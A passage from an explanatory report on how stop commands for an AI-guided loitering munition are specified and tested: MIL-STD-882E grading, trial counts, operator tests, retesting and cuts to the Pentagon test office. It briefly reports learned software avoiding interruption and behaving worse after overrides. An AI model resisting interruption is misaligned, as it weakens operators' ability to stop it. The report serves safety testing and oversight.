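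Learned software can also come to rely on the backup. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) trained agents with a safety system that corrected dangerous actions, then tested them without it. Some performed much worse, and whether an agent became dependent was partly due to the random numbers used in training. A munition trained this way could become more dangerous if its backup failed in flight.

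Overrides can also make software less safe after it regains control. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone that had to reach a destination while avoiding other aircraft. Its software kept a running memory of what it had observed. This memory kept updating during an override, when the software was not choosing the manoeuvres, and collisions became more likely after the software regained control. The best of three redesigns gave the software information about the interruption and cut these collisions by 74% without harming performance on uninterrupted flights.

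For the example munition, this favours a stop that ends the attack permanently. If an operator steers it away from the farm lorry and then hands control back, the software may be less reliable than it was before the override.

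## How a stop requirement is written and tested

The American directive's requirement for "clear procedures" to deactivate a weapon is too vague for a test team to pass or fail the example munition on it. The Department of Defense assigned its research and engineering chief to write more exact rules. That official must oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI, and works with the department's chief AI officer on the AI principles, including the one about disengaging weapons that behave in unintended ways.

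### A requirement that a weapon can fail

A testable stop requirement has to state the trigger, the maximum time, the resulting state, the conditions, the reliability and the confidence. For the example munition, it could read:

> If the operator sends a stop command at any time from launch until 2.1 seconds before impact, the munition shall start to break off within 1 second, miss the target, permanently disable its warhead, and fly to a disposal point the commander chose before launch. It shall do this in dives of up to 45 degrees, in winds of up to 10 metres a second, up to 20 kilometres from the operator, and under jamming of a stated strength. The maker shall show with 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of stop commands succeed.

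The 2.1 seconds consist of one second for the command and 1.1 seconds for the pull-up. The other figures are illustrative, but each part of the requirement closes a loophole.

| Part | What a maker could do without it |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Provide only a switch on the launcher |
| Maximum time | Count an abort that takes effect after impact |
| Resulting state | Let the munition climb away and dive on the same lorry again |
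| Conditions | Test only in calm air with no jamming |
| Reliability | Demonstrate one successful stop |
| Confidence | Claim 99.9% after ten successes |

A command sent between 2.1 seconds and one second before impact comes too late for a pull-up but can still make the warhead safe, so the contract needs a second sentence for that case. It also needs a sentence about the operator, who has to recognise the mistake and press the button within 7.9 seconds of the start of the dive to be in time for a pull-up. A buyer might require trained operators to do this for 90% of wrong targets.

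The jamming strength is probably the hardest figure to choose. If the buyer sets it too low, the munition will pass its tests and then fail to receive its operator's stop command in combat. If the buyer sets it above what any affordable radio can withstand, no munition will pass. Above the chosen strength, the munition's lost-link behaviour has to take over, and that behaviour needs its own requirement.

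### How MIL-STD-882 grades the danger

American weapons programmes decide how much safety work a hazard deserves with the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E, System Safety* (2012). The standard combines the severity of an accident with its probability. An accident that could kill someone is "catastrophic", the highest of four severity categories, so an attack on a farm lorry belongs there. An appendix gives example figures for probability:

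| Chance of the accident | Level | Risk if someone could die |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 10 | Frequent | High |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Probable | High |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Occasional | High |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Remote | Serious |
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Improbable | Medium |

If one flight in 1,000 ends in an attack on the wrong vehicle, the risk is rated high on this scale. A stop that prevents half of these attacks reduces the rate to 1 in 2,000 and the risk to serious. To reach medium, the maker would then have to reduce the rate by a further factor of more than 500. A fiftyfold reduction would leave the risk at serious.

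According to conference slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association, a committee chose these numbers and had too few levels to space them by factors of ten. The one-in-a-million figure came from the munitions field, where it seemed "unapproachable". Programmes can also choose what to count, such as flights, firings or years of service, and the choice can change the grade. If the chance of a wrong attack is only 1 in 2,000 per flight, an army that launches 10,000 munitions should still expect five.

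GlobalSpec's catalogue lists *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) as the current version of the standard. The change added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction that programmes include requirements for reducing it (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*). Their other presentation that month, *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), reports that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and might recommend a new edition. A U.S. Air Force (2026) supplement dated 1 May still uses the 2023 version.

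### How it grades software

The standard treats software differently because engineers cannot estimate a program's failure rate from past failures, as they can for a battery or a relay. It grades software by how much control the software has over dangerous hardware. It then combines that grade with the severity of the possible accident to give a criticality index, and software with an index of 1 requires the most work.

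| Category | What the software does | Example | Index if someone could die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controls hardware with no chance of safe intervention | A munition without a data link | 1 |
| 2 | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or shows information on which an operator must act at once | The example munition, and its operator's display | 1 |
| 3 | Needs someone or something else to complete the command, and has redundant safeguards | A well-protected munition that needs consent for each target | 2 |
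| 4 | Informs decisions, but no accident depends on the operator acting | A mission planning aid | 3 |
| 5 | Has no effect on safety | A training video player | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, at index 3 they can also skip the design analysis, and at index 4 they only have to run safety tests. Index 5 requires none of this work.

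Adding an abort link moves the munition from category 1 to category 2 but leaves its index at 1, so the maker must still take the same care with the targeting software. The operator's display also gets index 1 and needs as much scrutiny, because if it freezes for five seconds during a dive, the operator loses the chance to stop the attack. Code analysis is less useful for a neural network, though, because its behaviour depends mostly on millions of learned numbers that an engineer cannot read as instructions.

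If a programme leaves index 1 tasks undone, its manager has to record a high risk, then either pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk.

The standard also ranks five ways of reducing a danger, from best to worst: designing it out, making it less likely or less severe, adding a device that interrupts the accident, adding a warning, and using signs, procedures and training. Programmes should avoid relying on the last group alone when someone could die. The directive's "clear procedures" for deactivation belong in that group. An automatic abort would rank third, and an alarm for the operator fourth.

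An appendix rates the risk from a software error by how many independent barriers remain to prevent a fatal accident. The risk is high if none remain, serious if one does, and medium if two do. If the munition's software misidentifies a lorry inside the authorised area, the geofence does not prevent a strike, so the operator is the only barrier and the risk is serious. If jamming then cuts the operator's link, no barrier remains and the risk becomes high.

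### What testers of AI weapons must look for

The standard mostly concerns how engineers design and analyse a weapon. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests, in which typical users try a weapon under realistic conditions. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier tests that shape a design.

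The manual requires testers to keep test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data and false or misleading inputs. If the testers use images from new places, a vehicle-recognition network could no longer score well just by learning the background in one collection of images. Testers must also measure how quickly the system responds to its user, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. These two measurements correspond to the munition and operator parts of the model requirement.

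The tests also cover electronic attack. The manual names "cognitive electronic attack", which generally means jamming or deception that adapts to its target. It also lists attacks on the AI itself: corrupting its data, probing it with queries, fooling it with altered inputs and extracting information from it. Testers have to connect live equipment to simulations so they can safely explore failures and degraded states. For the munition, that could mean sending a stop command while the satellite signal is false, the video is late and the uplink works only half the time.

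After a weapon is fielded, test organisations must support monitoring, including "automated alert or disengage systems" and ways to return to an earlier software version or a safer mode. They must also make it possible to detect data drift, which occurs when inputs in the field stop resembling those in the tests, for example after the enemy repaints its vehicles.

The manual does not give a maximum stopping time or a minimum success rate, so each programme has to set its own. It also excludes reinforcement learning until test methods for it mature, so it is least useful for systems trained that way. Those systems most need their stops tested, because reinforcement learning is the kind of training most likely to teach software to avoid interruption.

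### How many trials are enough

If a stop works with probability *R*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is *R*ⁿ. To claim 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough trials that a munition with exactly that reliability would pass no more than 5% of the time. Solving 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05 gives 2,995 trials without a failure. For 99% reliability the number is 299. Each failure raises the number needed:

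| Success rate to show | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

A munition that is 99.9% reliable would almost certainly fail the 2,995-trial test. Even one that is 99.99% reliable would fail about a quarter of the time. The maker therefore needs either a munition much more reliable than the contract requires or a test plan that allows a few failures over more trials.

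Unlike most munition tests, a successful stop test can leave the munition intact for reuse. With an inert warhead and software that resets after each trial, a munition could make 15 dives in a 30-minute flight, and 200 flights would cover all 2,995 trials. But reusing a few munitions reveals little about manufacturing faults. If one munition in 500 leaves the factory with a badly soldered receiver, a test that reuses ten good ones will miss the fault.

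The results also apply only to the conditions tested. If all 2,995 trials take place without jamming, they don't measure the success rate under jamming. Testing five conditions separately to the same level would take 14,975 trials. Range engineers have the same problem with rocket termination systems, and rely largely on design rules and component tests instead.

Proving that the stop works 99.9% of the time, rather than 99%, may not be worth the money. Suppose the munition selects 100 wrong targets in 10,000 attacks and its operators send a timely stop for 50 of them. On average, 50.5 wrong attacks go ahead if the stop works 99% of the time, and 50.05 if it works 99.9% of the time. Ten times as many trials would help prevent less than half an attack, so the army would do more good by spending the money on helping operators send timely stops more often.

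### Simulation, bench tests and proof

A simulator can fly the munition through a million dives, including ones too dangerous or rare to attempt with a real aircraft. It can also run all 960 combinations of four dive angles, five wind speeds, four jamming strengths, three distances and four altitudes. Testers could cover every pair of these values in perhaps two dozen range flights, but they might miss a fault that appears only in a steep dive with a tailwind and strong jamming.

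A simulation cannot reveal a fault that its model leaves out, even if a million simulated runs succeed. If the programmers forgot that a hill reflects radio signals, no simulated command will fail because of a reflection. The manual therefore requires testers to check how faithfully a simulation represents the weapon and its surroundings. They could, for example, compare the simulation's predictions with a few hundred real dives.

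In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers put the real flight computer, radio receiver and fuze safety unit on a bench and feed them simulated sensor signals. This can expose problems that don't appear in a pure simulation, such as a computer that ignores commands during a two-second restart. The test usually leaves out the strain of a real dive, an antenna that points the wrong way when the aircraft banks, and the human operator.

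A formal proof covers every case within a mathematical model. For example, engineers could prove that no sequence of messages takes the munition's software from "stopped" back to "diving". Trials could not establish this, because some sequence might always remain untested. However, the proof does not cover a broken wire or a mistake in the requirement itself. If the requirement allows three seconds for a stop that needs to take one, engineers can correctly prove that a stop meets the requirement even though it comes too late.

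### Operators and opponents

To test the operators, a range team could show them real or simulated dives, make some of the targets wrong without warning, and time each response. Showing a success rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence would take 103 wrong targets if the operators missed five. If only 1 target in 100 is wrong, as might be the case in service, the team needs about 10,300 dives. If one in five is wrong, it needs only 515, but the operators will learn to expect mistakes and watch more closely than they would in combat. A sensible plan would use the 515-dive test to measure how long decisions take, and a smaller number of long, dull sessions to measure whether operators notice wrong targets at all.

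The 103 cases should also be spread across many operators. If one expert handles them all, the test measures that expert's performance rather than that of the soldiers who will use the weapon.

A red team plays the enemy and looks for ways to block the stop or trigger it falsely. Random trials are a poor substitute, because an enemy does not choose conditions at random. Suppose the stop fails only when a jammer transmits for one second in every ten. Thousands of trials with steady jamming could miss this, but a red team that studies the receiver might find it quickly.

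In the Modern War Institute essay on slow recovery of permission, Oktenli proposes that testers record what the weapon is allowed to do at each moment of such an attack, as well as whether its classifier makes a mistake. They could then see whether the weapon loses permission at the point its designers declared, regains it too early, or keeps an old approval after a software change. This seems a useful addition, because a munition that regains permission on false evidence but finds no target would look harmless in a test that counted only the munition's own attacks.

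### Retesting after an update

The directive requires the armed services to retest a weapon after changes, to confirm that "critical safety features have not been degraded". As well as tests of each new operating state, this may mean operational testing of the whole weapon again if the update changes the state transition matrix, which records the states a system can move between. A simple matrix for the munition might look like this:

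| From | To holding | To searching | To diving | To stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Searching | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Diving | Yes | No | – | Yes |
| Stopped | No | No | No | – |

"Holding" means circling without permission to attack. The last column shows that a stop works from every other state, and the last row shows that it is permanent.

Suppose an update lets the munition follow a moving vehicle before it dives. The new "following" state adds eight possible transitions to the original 12. If the programmers forget to connect the stop command to this state, the command won't work while the munition is following a vehicle, but the munition will still pass every test written for the old version.

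The matrix does not reveal every dangerous change. Retraining the recognition network adds no states to the matrix, but the munition may start diving on vehicles it used to ignore. Testers need to repeat the target tests with new images after such an update. They may not need to repeat thousands of stop trials if the stop uses separate hardware and software that the update did not change, which is a practical reason to keep the stop separate.

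Software updates are likely to become more frequent. The Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) issued *DoW Instruction 8430.01, Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) to speed up software delivery and "maximize lethality in an era of software-defined warfare". It took effect on 8 September. The HALO Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would require continuous monitoring to identify when a change in the weapon or its surroundings calls for new tests or another legal review.

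### Published results and the test office

There is little public evidence on how well override functions work. The safety pilots on the X-62A never had to disengage its AI during the dogfights, so those flights do not give a success rate for emergency disengagement. Hawley described continuing errors in Patriot operational tests but did not report how many stop commands the crews sent or how many arrived in time. Militaries may keep such figures secret because an enemy could use them.

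The Pentagon office that oversees operational tests has also become much smaller. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation more than 40 years ago, after concerns that the armed services were not testing weapons adequately (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). In a memo of 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). The office had employed 94 people, and the memo also ended contractor support within seven days unless leaders requested an exception (The Washington Times, 2025).

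In 2026 the GAO found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests of 173 weapon systems. The office had lost many of the civilian staff who assess individual programmes, and now has 46 posts, or almost four systems for each person. An August letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites a press report that the Pentagon was also cutting the office's budget by 80%. The latest budget request would cut it by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, while the Senate committee's draft defence bill would give the office new duties for testing autonomous weapons and create a repository of incidents.

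Under the directive, this office sets standards for retesting and data collection and decides when a new operating state needs further tests. These are among the most important decisions for a stop. The office still has these duties after the cuts, but fewer people to carry them out.

### The case for fielding weapons sooner

Hegseth argued that the Pentagon's independent test office had redundant and nonessential functions that slowed the delivery of the best weapons to troops. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). The armed services have their own test organisations, which can still test weapons when the oversight office is smaller.

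Delaying a new munition for more tests can also lead to deaths. Suppose an army makes 1,000 attacks a year with a weapon that hits the wrong target 2% of the time, and the new munition would reduce that to 1%. Waiting a year would mean ten more attacks that hit the wrong target. The enemy may also change its jamming during that year, making some of the test results out of date.

This argument depends on the 1% error rate being correct. If the new munition's real error rate in an unfamiliar town is 5%, fielding it early adds 30 wrong attacks a year instead of preventing ten. A fairly short test can distinguish between the two rates. If testers stage 200 attacks in realistic, unfamiliar places and reject the munition when it chooses more than four wrong targets, they will pass a munition with a 1% error rate about 95% of the time and one with a 5% rate only about 3% of the time. At 15 dives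 a flight, the test takes 14 flights. The harm caused by delay is a reason to start with such short tests and postpone trying to show 99.9% reliability, but it does not justify skipping the short tests.

Critics of the cuts to the Pentagon's test office mainly fear the loss of an independent judge. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defence officials said the cuts could speed up fielding but might remove critical oversight. The Project On Government Oversight's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* (2025) notes that operational tests show whether a weapon is useful in combat, not only whether it meets its specifications. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the reduction "dangerous", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts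 to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). The service that wants a munition and the company that sells it both have reasons to dismiss a failed stop as a fluke, so someone else should probably decide which trials count.

The deputy secretary can waive the directive's senior review when there is an urgent need. The waiver does not cover the testing rules, which are in a separate section, so the service still has to test the munition's stop. But senior officials check the test results as part of that review, so if it is waived, the directive no longer requires them to look at the results before fielding.

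An army could also continue testing after it fields the munition. On each flight, the operator could send three test messages that the receiver acknowledges without stopping the munition, so 1,000 flights would provide 3,000 checks of the link under real jamming. These checks would not test the pull-up or the warhead's safety unit, so the army would still need dives on a range for those.
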